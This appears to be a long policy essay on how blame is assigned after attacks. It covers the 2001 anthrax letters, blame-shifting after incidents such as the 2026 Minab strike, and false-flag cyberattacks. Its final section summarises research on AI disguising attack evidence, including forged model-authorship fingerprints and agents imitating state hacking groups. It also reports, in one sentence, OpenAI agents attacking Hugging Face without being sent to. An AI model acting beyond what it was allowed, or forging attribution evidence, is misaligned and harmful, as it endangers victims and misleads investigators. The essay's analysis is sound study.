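In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators in the United States, killing five people. Early suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq. Nearly seven years later the FBI blamed a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. By then Congress had passed several laws against biological attack, created a new agency and raised yearly spending about fivefold. It later reversed very little of this. Still, the early suspicion of foreigners probably wasn't the main cause of these changes, because much of the money came after an American had become the best-known suspect.

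### Al-Qaeda, Iraq and the bentonite report

The letters were mailed from Princeton, New Jersey, in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October. The first batch included letters to NBC News and the *New York Post*, and the second went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 17 people fell ill and survived. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

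The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so al-Qaeda was a natural suspect. Iraq became a suspect partly because ABC News reported on 26 October that the powder in the Daschle letter contained bentonite, an additive it described as a trademark of Saddam Hussein's biological weapons programme. Bentonite is a common clay used in products such as cat litter, and later tests found none in the powder.

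The White House had denied the report just before it aired, and ABC broadcast the denial that evening. On 1 November ABC reported that, according to the White House, further analysis had ruled out bentonite. Salon's *The unresolved story of ABC News' false Saddam-anthrax reports* (2007) argued that the network never properly retracted the story. The reporter, Brian Ross, told Adweek that viewers had known within a week. He was right about the date, but the correction was weak because he attributed it only to the White House, although his own sources had also told him they were wrong, and the same broadcast mentioned silica as another additive. Investigators later concluded that the spores had taken up the silicon naturally.

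The claim that Iraq was responsible continued to influence people after it was corrected, as first accounts often do. Salon quotes *Washington Post* columnist Richard Cohen, who wrote in 2004 that anthrax had contributed to his support for invading Iraq. Some officials also favored the theory. Wayne Downing, a White House counter-terrorism adviser, reportedly shouted "This is definitely Saddam!" after an early forensic test.

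But the government never formally blamed Iraq or al-Qaeda for the letters. In November 2001 the *Weekly Standard*, which favoured the theory that the letters came from abroad, complained that the White House was resisting it. The mistaken blame was therefore a widespread suspicion, which some officials shared, rather than a political attribution like the one that followed NotPetya.

### From Hatfill to Ivins

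The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which only 15 American and three foreign laboratories were known to hold, so investigators looked closely at American researchers. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft called one of them, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest".

Hatfill had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, until 1999. Two days before each mailing, he had picked up an antibiotic that treats anthrax, and his training slides described an anthrax attack by post. Investigators eventually accepted that he had a persistent sinus infection and that biodefence trainers often used such scenarios. Hatfill sued the government over leaks about him, and the Justice Department settled in June 2008 for about $5.8 million.

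Genetic tests developed for the case had meanwhile led the FBI to a flask of spores called RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, kept the flask at the same institute, and Hatfill had never had access to it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The FBI publicly named him as the sole culprit the following week. That was six years and ten months after the first diagnosis became public, far longer than even the slow American finding on NotPetya took.

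The case against Ivins is circumstantial but substantial. He worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and could not give a good reason. He gave investigators questionable samples from the flask. The envelopes most like those used in the attacks came from a batch sold at his local post office. The Department of Justice also thought he had a motive, because he feared the end of the vaccine programme he had worked on for more than 20 years. The attacks revived the programme. If he meant them to, the letters' Islamist wording was a deliberate deception.

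No jury ever tested this evidence. The letters carried no fingerprints, and the only human DNA on them came from an FBI technician. Investigators compared the photocopied notes with samples from more than 1,000 copying machines and found no match. The FBI had also gathered a good deal of circumstantial evidence against Hatfill, who was innocent.

At the FBI's request, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the panel agreed the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask RMR-1029 as the source, but found that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately. If the flask was the source, someone would also have had to grow more spores from its contents before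 filling the letters. The panel did not judge whether Ivins was guilty or see classified material.

The Justice Department then briefly seemed to contradict itself. The family of the first victim, Robert Stevens, was suing the government for $50 million over alleged negligence at the Army institute. The FBI maintained that Ivins had made the powder at the institute, but the department's civil lawyers, defending the suit, seemed to suggest that someone could have prepared it elsewhere. ProPublica's *Justice Department Retracts Court Filings That Undercut FBI's Anthrax Case* reported that the department withdrew the statements a day after journalists drew attention to them. The lawyers had an obvious reason to make the argument, since blaming an insider exposed the government to lawsuits.

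On balance, the evidence that the spores came from an American laboratory is stronger than the evidence that Ivins mailed them. Even the American origin is not completely settled, because tests on samples from an unnamed overseas site gave inconsistent signs of the Ames strain. The panel wanted further review of those tests.

### What Congress built in the meantime

Congress began spending before anyone had identified a culprit. President Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation to counter bioterrorism on 10 January 2002, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. Much of the later research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal funder of medical research.

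| Year | Federal spending on defence against bioweapons | NIAID biodefence budget | Registered high-containment (BSL-3) laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | $42 million | No comparable count |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | $187 million | No comparable count |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | $1,162 million | No comparable count |
| 2004 | $7.2 billion | $1,600 million | 415 |
| 2005 | About $6.5 billion | $1,658 million | 782 |
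| 2006 | About $6.5 billion | $1,664 million (estimate) | 1,086 |
| 2007 | About $6.5 billion | – | 1,176 |
| 2008 | – | – | 1,362 |

The first four federal totals come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The later, rounded totals come from an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists and exclude Project BioShield and a one-off payment to the Postal Service. The NIAID figures come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), and the 2003 figure excludes $371 million for buildings.

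The laboratory counts come from GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) and cover facilities registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. BSL-3 laboratories are built for work on germs that can spread through the air and kill, including anthrax. Many other BSL-3 laboratories do not have to register because they handle no regulated pathogens, so nobody knew the national total.

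The dates suggest that Congress was not acting on a belief that the letters came from abroad. NIAID's biodefence budget rose by almost $1 billion in fiscal 2003. The administration had requested the increase in February 2002, but Congress approved it a year later, when Hatfill, an American, had been in the news for months. The September 11 attacks better explain the increase. Al-Qaeda was seeking biological weapons in 2001, though investigators found no link between it and the letters.

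Three laws gave agencies more lasting powers. Before the attacks, CDC regulated only the transfer of certain dangerous pathogens between laboratories. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended its authority to anyone who possessed or used them, and gave the Department of Agriculture similar powers over threats to animals and plants. Laboratories had to register, report thefts and accept unannounced inspections, and the FBI had to check anyone who would have access. By April 2009, 13 organisations had received fines totalling about $2 million. CDC had gained a kind of compulsory access to laboratories that no federal agency yet has to AI developers.

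This part of the act was at least as relevant to a domestic attacker as to a foreign one, because it dealt with the laboratories a pathogen might come from. Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, focused on protecting and treating victims. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had few ordinary customers, and let regulators authorise unapproved products in an emergency.

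A 2006 law then created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help companies develop such products. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* quotes the law's purpose as preparing for emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural". Because its mission was so broad, BARDA did not depend on any theory about the letters.

### After the suspect became an insider

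The Army set up a task force on laboratory security the day after the FBI presented its case against Ivins. CDC inspectors spent two weeks at his institute in September 2008, and their findings from its inventory records contributed to a decision to suspend work there. In January 2009 President Bush ordered a government-wide review of how laboratories screen their staff.

The military had already been screening people who worked with dangerous pathogens. Its rules from 2004 and 2006 required these workers to be mentally stable and trustworthy, and required supervisors to keep assessing them. In November 2007 the Army barred Ivins from its high-containment laboratories. According to GAO, it also certified him under the screening programme at about the same time.

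Scientists resisted stricter rules. A federal advisory board found too little evidence that formal screening programmes caught dangerous insiders to justify the burden of a national one. GAO noted that Ivins, if guilty, was one culprit among several thousand people with similar opportunities over some 60 years. It also doubted that laboratories could ever keep a perfect inventory, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. In 2012 the government nevertheless tightened its rules, requiring laboratories to assess whether staff were suitable before giving them access to the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax.

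None of this reduced the number of laboratories. In 2009 the United States had seven laboratories at BSL-4, the highest containment level, and GAO expected 13 once those planned or under construction were finished. One project was a replacement for Ivins's own institute. Total spending also stayed high. Civilian biodefence spending was $6.42 billion in fiscal 2012, according to a budget study summarised by the Virtual Biosecurity Center, though that figure does not cover exactly the same programmes as the earlier totals.

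The insider finding should have called the expansion itself into question, because more laboratories meant more people with the skills and access to do what Ivins allegedly did. The number of people with permission to handle regulated pathogens rose from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008. GAO warned that the risk from insiders might grow as well, and found that no agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk. The response to an attack using AI could likewise increase the risk from insiders if it gives more officials and contractors early access to models that are good at hacking.

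### Other threats

Supporters of the spending argued, with good reason, that the country needed better defences against disease whoever had sent the letters. NIAID made this case in 2005, after more than 750 microbiologists complained in an open letter that biodefence was taking money from other research. It said the biodefence money was additional, and that its budget for everything else had grown from $2.0 billion in 2001 to $2.6 billion in 2005. Biodefence funds also paid for work on tuberculosis, influenza and SARS, a new disease that spread internationally in 2003.

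NIAID was defending its own budget, but its figures support the claim that other research kept growing. Some of the rise in biodefence funding was relabelling, because the new budget took over studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had once covered. NIAID added that the administration had already decided to give the money to "some entity", and that the military or the Department of Homeland Security might have received it instead. This suggests that the decision to spend came before the choice of institution.

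The 2012 budget figures also support the reply, since 90% of the money went to programmes with both biodefence and other purposes. The reply became stronger during the Covid-19 pandemic, when BARDA helped pay for vaccines and regulators used the BioShield law's emergency power to authorise them before full approval.

But a later use does not show that the original scale was right. As late as 2009, GAO could not find any government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed. Individual agencies had built what they thought they needed and could get money for. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of the federal money since 2001 had gone to preventing biological attacks.

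The broad usefulness of these programmes better explains why they survived than why they were created. Without September 11 and the letters, Congress would probably not have multiplied NIAID's biodefence budget almost fortyfold in three years, however good the case for studying influenza. But *Giants on Clay Feet* describes only a brief surge of spending on state and local laboratories.

### Solar Sunrise

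The Pentagon also suspected the wrong culprit, though much more briefly, in February 1998, when hackers broke into at least 11 of its unclassified computer systems in intrusions known as Solar Sunrise. The United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Gulf at the time, in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced part of the hackers' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. This and the timing made officials wonder whether Iraq was attacking (National Security Archive, 2023).

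After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had guided them. The Pentagon still set up its first joint cyber defence task force that December. The task force later became part of Cyber Command, but that alone does not show that Cyber Command originated in a mistake about Iraq.

The Pentagon already had reason to create a network defense task force before the Solar Sunrise intrusions, which probably added urgency. In 1997, an exercise called Eligible Receiver had shown that the military could not coordinate its response to an attack on its networks and was unsure of its legal authority. A 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Solar Sunrise "confirmed" the exercise's findings. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) credits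 both events with leading to the task force, while another of the Archive's accounts gives more of the credit to the exercise.

The suspicion of Iraq cannot explain the decision, because the Pentagon had known for months that the hackers were teenagers. If anything, the correction strengthened the case for better defences, since a hostile government could presumably do much more than three teenagers. The FBI also gained from the episode. In May 1998 President Clinton formally gave its new infrastructure protection centre the job of coordinating the federal response to such attacks. But the centre had opened in February, while the intrusions were still going on, so the intrusions cannot have been the original reason for creating it.

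By the autumn, the main disputes over the task force were about its powers and staffing. The Navy resisted giving it automatic authority over other commands' computers during an attack, and objected to a draft that put Air Force officers in both top posts.

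## How do companies and agencies shift blame after an incident?

In the anthrax lawsuit, the government's lawyers briefly shifted blame away from the Army laboratory that the FBI had held responsible. Companies and agencies can shift blame like this without lying, because most incidents have several real causes and they can stress the one that harms them least. Their accounts are therefore often partly true, which makes self-serving ones hard to spot.

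### Three ways to avoid blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians may look for a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else, or even give up power that could have earned them credit. Similarly, an agency that expects blame after an incident may prefer to have less authority rather than use the incident to gain more. CISA's reluctance to become a regulator after the Colonial Pipeline attack may be an example.

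Hood's *The Blame Game* describes three main strategies for avoiding blame. Officials can change the story by making excuses or disputing how bad the harm was. They can delegate the task so that someone else is formally responsible. They can also write rules that remove their own discretion, so they can later say they followed procedure. A military that buys targeting software and requires an officer to approve each target has done some delegating and some rule-writing, whatever its reasons.

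Delegation and rules have to be in place before an incident, so afterwards officials mostly have to rely on how they present it. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) tested the hypothesis that officials retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. It used about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. The pattern fitted loosely. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, but they did not begin with a simple denial. The results also cast doubt on whether delegation protects ministers and how well presentation works.

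Motive is hard to prove in such cases. Boerbaitz points out in a review of Hood's book that an official may delegate a task because specialists do it better, and that the same decision can both deflect blame and improve the service.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that the human could not fully control. The human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame and protecting the technology much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

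One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment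 in 2023.

Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead of the operator, as happened after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has traced the fault.

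Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and AI have had mixed results. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 people a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied the system's abilities between groups. People were willing to blame the AI, and the more sophisticated it was, the more blame they shifted to it from its human user. An agency that stresses how advanced its software is might therefore take some blame off its own staff.

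Edmond Awad and colleagues found a pattern closer to the crumple zone in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Their participants divided the blame for a pedestrian's death between two drivers, one of them sometimes a machine, who shared control of a car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty automated cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

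The results may differ because Awad's human drivers had visibly made a mistake of their own. Both experiments used fictional scenarios, and neither included an AI developer defending itself in public.

### Who benefits from which culprit

| Party | Convenient culprit | Finding it would rather avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | A foreign spy, or a model nobody could have predicted | Its staff saw warnings and carried on |
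| Agency that used the AI | The vendor's software | Its own officials used poor judgment |
| Software vendor | The customer's data, or the person who approved the action | Its product made the mistake likely |
| Security service | A foreign adversary | An accident, or an American insider |
| State attorney general | A careless company | A foreign state that no state court can reach |

These incentives do not show why anyone gave a particular explanation, and some of them conflict. Blaming an unpredictable model may give a developer a better defence in court, but it will frighten customers and give legislators a reason to restrict the model. Blaming foreign spies makes the developer look like a victim, but it makes export controls more likely.

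Organizations sometimes give accounts that hurt them, as OpenAI did when it admitted flaws in its own training methods. Such an admission deserves more trust than an account that clears whoever gives it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. American planners had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Egypt Independent.

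President Trump initially blamed Iran, later said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation (WRTV, *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

Trump started at Hood's second stage by blaming someone else, then moved to waiting for an inquiry. The administration seems to have stopped there. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The British ministers had taken only two or three weeks to do so.

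Officials speaking anonymously have since described several causes, which point to different institutions.

The first is old intelligence. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times (2026) added that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for that agency.

The second account comes from three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this is right, it is the most damaging account for the military, because its people overrode a warning from its own software.

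The third is over-reliance on AI. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and identifying targets. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

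The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the case by naming only one cause. The review listed several failures, and the Pentagon has not published any finding. The three causes are also compatible, since software can recommend a target from stale data and a hurried officer can then dismiss the alert about it.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly worked with Maven at the time. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. According to RT, a Russian state outlet, he also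 said that the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's "red lines".

Amodei's ignorance is plausible because Anthropic cannot see what a model does once it runs on Pentagon systems. The point about human decisions suits Anthropic, since it keeps the strike outside the company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but it is probably also true. David Petraeus, a retired general who has no part in the inquiry, said in October that he also believed a human had made the final decision.

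But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. An officer with only moments to approve a recommendation has full responsibility for the decision but little real control over it, much like Elish's operators. In the leaks so far, most of the blame has fallen on agencies, staffing and software, so Minab is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. It could become a clearer one if the Pentagon disciplines a junior officer.

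Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections. By 26 November, three weeks after the vote, the Pentagon still had not released them.

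The military has not lost any control over software by blaming it. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. The strike did not cause that decision, since the Pentagon had already announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, but the leaked findings evidently did not prevent it. The Pentagon ran the inquiry and still controls when others can read the results.

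### Accusing Chinese laboratories of copying

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee on China.

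Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories' copying of American models strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. Some people had taken the laboratories' quick progress as a sign that the restrictions were failing. Anthropic replied that much of this progress depended on the copying, and that large-scale copying requires advanced chips.

Amodei had publicly defended chip controls more than a year earlier, so the accusation supported a policy that Anthropic already wanted. It also gave Anthropic a flattering explanation for its rivals' success, and drew attention away from how so many fraudulent accounts had got past the company's checks.

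The accusation of copying is still probably sound. Anthropic hosts Claude and can see who is asking what. It said it had linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses and other technical data, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which ordinary customers do not do. Critics pointed out that American developers had trained on other people's writing without permission. That is a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it does not make the accusation less likely to be true.

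The claim that copying explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress is weaker. Anthropic can tell from its logs what the laboratories collected, but not how much their models improved as a result. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for model training, although well-chosen examples can have a larger effect than their number suggests. Outsiders could not test either claim because Anthropic did not publish the logs.

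The accusation may also have hurt Anthropic, because distillation is the best argument for the June export-control letter that took Fable offline. That is a reason to be careful about inferring a company's motives from who benefits.

### Which checks help

The Uber crash and the Minab strike differ in who controlled the investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board did not answer to Uber, and it reported the software failures within two months. The Pentagon has been investigating itself for nine months. The independent investigation of the Uber crash did not prevent prosecutors from charging only the safety driver, but the public at least learned about the disabled brakes.

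*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Making these steps automatic would matter as much as making them independent, because officials could not decide case by case whether an inquiry was convenient. Commanders would resist a pause during a war, but a fixed date for publishing the findings, with secret details removed, would be easier to accept and would have prevented a delay past the election.

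Investigators also need records of how people and software worked together. Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as software, so it can pass every test even if pilots cannot safely take over from it. For a system like Maven, useful records would include the age of the data behind each recommendation, the alerts the operator saw, and the time the operator had to decide. These would help investigators distinguish between the three accounts of Minab. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools that help prevent civilian harm.

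A company that makes accusations like Anthropic's could let an outside researcher examine a sample of the logs under a confidentiality agreement. The accused laboratories could answer specific claims if they knew which accounts the company meant.

Leaders may also overestimate what they gain by shifting blame. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves ran experiments using both invented and real crises and found that the public thought better of executives who accepted responsibility than of those who deflected it. But an admission is riskier for a company than for a politician, because a plaintiff can use it in court, as California has done with one from OpenAI.

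## Could an AI-enabled attack be made to look like someone else's?

An attacker can make an AI-enabled attack look like someone else's, at least for a few days or weeks. Attackers have left misleading evidence in several well-known cyberattacks, and AI makes some of that evidence easier to produce. Investigators eventually recognized the best-documented deceptions, but an official with emergency powers can act long before investigators reach that point.

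In a false flag, the attacker makes an attack look like someone else's work. An accuser can also create a false finding by forging evidence or using only the evidence that fits, even if there was no attack. Investigators can also make an honest mistake, as some of those who suspected Iraq of the anthrax letters probably did. More evidence helps against a false flag or an honest mistake, but it does little against a dishonest accuser, who may already have the right evidence and be hiding it.

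### Jihadists, North Koreans and Iranians

On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers took all 12 channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted threats against France on its social media accounts. They called themselves the Cyber Caliphate and posed as supporters of Islamic State. Gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe.

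France's cyber agency told the broadcaster's head, Yves Bigot, to say only that the messages claimed to come from Islamic State, according to the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*. The hackers had prepared more thoroughly than their slogans suggested, entering the network in January, studying how the station transmitted its programmes, and writing software to destroy the equipment. By 10 June, a judicial source had told French media that investigators suspected APT28, a Russian hacking group (DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015)).

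The security company Trend Micro was less sure. It recognised malware associated with APT28 but could not definitively connect it to the April attack, and *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* (2015) called a false flag "somewhat out of character" for the group. France did not publicly blame Russia's GRU until its Foreign Ministry published *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). This was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence, according to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services* (2025).

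The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* describes the deception as good enough to mislead the French authorities, although the cyber agency's advice to Bigot suggests that its staff had early doubts. The deception does not seem to have given any institution new power. France passed a law expanding surveillance that summer, but the government had introduced the bill in March, before the attack.

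The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea disguised themselves more carefully. Their malware, known as Olympic Destroyer, disrupted thousands of computers around the opening ceremony on 9 February. The component that wiped files resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools automatically add a hidden record to programs, and the one in this component was identical to the one in a known Lazarus file. An analyst who noticed the match would naturally conclude that the same people had built both.

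Kaspersky noticed it on 13 February and thought it "too good to be true". Its analysts compared the record with the rest of the file and found that the record described much older programming tools than the hackers had used. Someone had copied it from the Lazarus file. The analysts also found another version of the malware, apparently built in a hurry just after the attack began, in which the hackers had forgotten to fake the record.

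On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) also warned that the attack's similarities to the work of different groups might be a false flag. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Intezer had found links to China. About two weeks after the attack, unnamed American officials blamed Russian military spies, while the Games' organisers refused to say whether Russia was responsible (South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*). The organisers' restraint was sensible, because North and South Korean athletes had just marched together at the ceremony, and a hasty accusation could have ended that diplomatic opening.

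The October 2020 charges over NotPetya also covered the Olympic attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reports that prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed false flag.

It is less clear whether Turla, another group that investigators suspect is based in Russia, wanted to frame anybody. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the NSA found that Turla had acquired Iranian hackers' tools and was using them on its own targets. According to the NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), Turla also searched computers in at least 35 countries for entry points the Iranians had left, and broke into an Iranian group's own systems. The victims would have thought the attackers were Iranian, as RFE/RL noted. But the advisory describes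 Turla's purpose as gathering intelligence, so misleading investigators may only have been a side benefit.

Investigators worked this out partly from the order of events. On some victims' machines, someone using an internet address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a tool that Turla later used. The NCSC had already published two advisories correctly identifying Turla as a user of these tools before it learned that the tools were very likely Iranian. SC Media reported that the campaign lasted 18 months.

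| Case | False suspect | First public sign of the deception | Government finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV5Monde, April 2015 | Islamic State | June 2015 | April 2025 |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | North Korea | February 2018 | October 2020 |
| Turla, under way by November 2017 | Iranian hackers | June 2019, in a report by the security firm Symantec | October 2019 |

These cases cannot show how often false flags succeed, because if nobody had exposed them, they would still look like ordinary attacks by Islamic State, North Korea and Iran.

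### Cheaper disguises

Imitating another group's writing or code used to take skill and patience. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained a small AI model to rewrite one commercial model's summaries so that they looked like another's. Automated classifiers identified the source of the original summaries about 86% of the time, but attributed the rewritten ones to the imitated model about 61% of the time. An attacker might therefore try a new kind of false flag, making one company's agents look like a rival's. However, the classifiers used only the text, and the real developer's server logs would still show which model had written it.

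Code carries similar traces. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy in identifying which of 20 AI models had written a program. This is of limited help to investigators, because a popular model has millions of users. AI can also disguise a human programmer's style, though Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, found it hard to do this without breaking the program. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models are far better at coding.

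An attacker can also imitate a group's methods. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling AI agents to behave like one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea and attack simulated networks. In ten attacks on a weakly protected company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the public profile of the group they imitated. The researchers concluded that individuals can now operate like state hackers, and that this fundamentally undermines attribution based on methods.

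That goes too far. Hacking groups share many techniques, and the experiment did not measure whether an analyst would name the wrong group. The agents also wrote no custom malware, which is often one of the best clues to a real group. In another ten attacks, on a better-protected network, they rarely got far enough to resemble any group in particular. (The lead researchers work for a company that develops AI security tools.)

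The more convincing result is that all five imitations began the same way, because one model was running them all. If spies and criminals use the same few models, analysts will have less evidence to tell them apart. This would most likely lead to more unsolved attacks and an occasional false accusation.

AI also makes an attacker's nationality harder to judge. In 2025 Ukraine's cyber response team found malware that sent requests to a Chinese open-weight model through Hugging Face, an American company (The Hacker News (2025)). The hackers appear to have been the Russian group APT28, although anyone judging by the model alone would have suspected China.

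A stolen account can mislead investigators in much the same way. SiliconANGLE reports that a group with suspected links to China has apparently been running open-weight models inside other organisations' hijacked cloud accounts, where the models' developers cannot see the prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers also get anonymous access to commercial models through middlemen. Even accurate account records could then lead investigators to an innocent customer.

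Human hackers tend to keep office hours, take national holidays and make characteristic mistakes in foreign languages. Analysts use these habits as clues, but an autonomous agent lacks them unless someone imposes them. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, expect attribution to become more complex and more vulnerable to false signals from machines.

People are still involved in these attacks, however. As of September 2026, Google had not seen criminals or spies carry out a fully autonomous attack (eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*). OpenAI's agents did something close to that in July when they attacked Hugging Face, but nobody had sent them to do it. Someone usually still chooses the targets, and those choices can reveal a lot about who is behind an attack.

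AI can also undermine an attacker's disguise. Google's analysts concluded that criminals had used AI to write one attack program, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. In malware from suspected Russian hackers, the AI-written comments identified blocks of harmless code as unused, revealing that they were decoys.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

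An attacker who can imitate North Korean code still has to get computers, pay for things and communicate with whoever gave the orders, and investigators can look for evidence of all three. The FBI recovered most of the Colonial Pipeline ransom by following the payments, and the NSA could reportedly judge who was behind the Sony attack from inside North Korea's networks. Faking an order inside another government's network is much harder than faking a file, though it may not be impossible, since Turla got deep into an Iranian group's systems.

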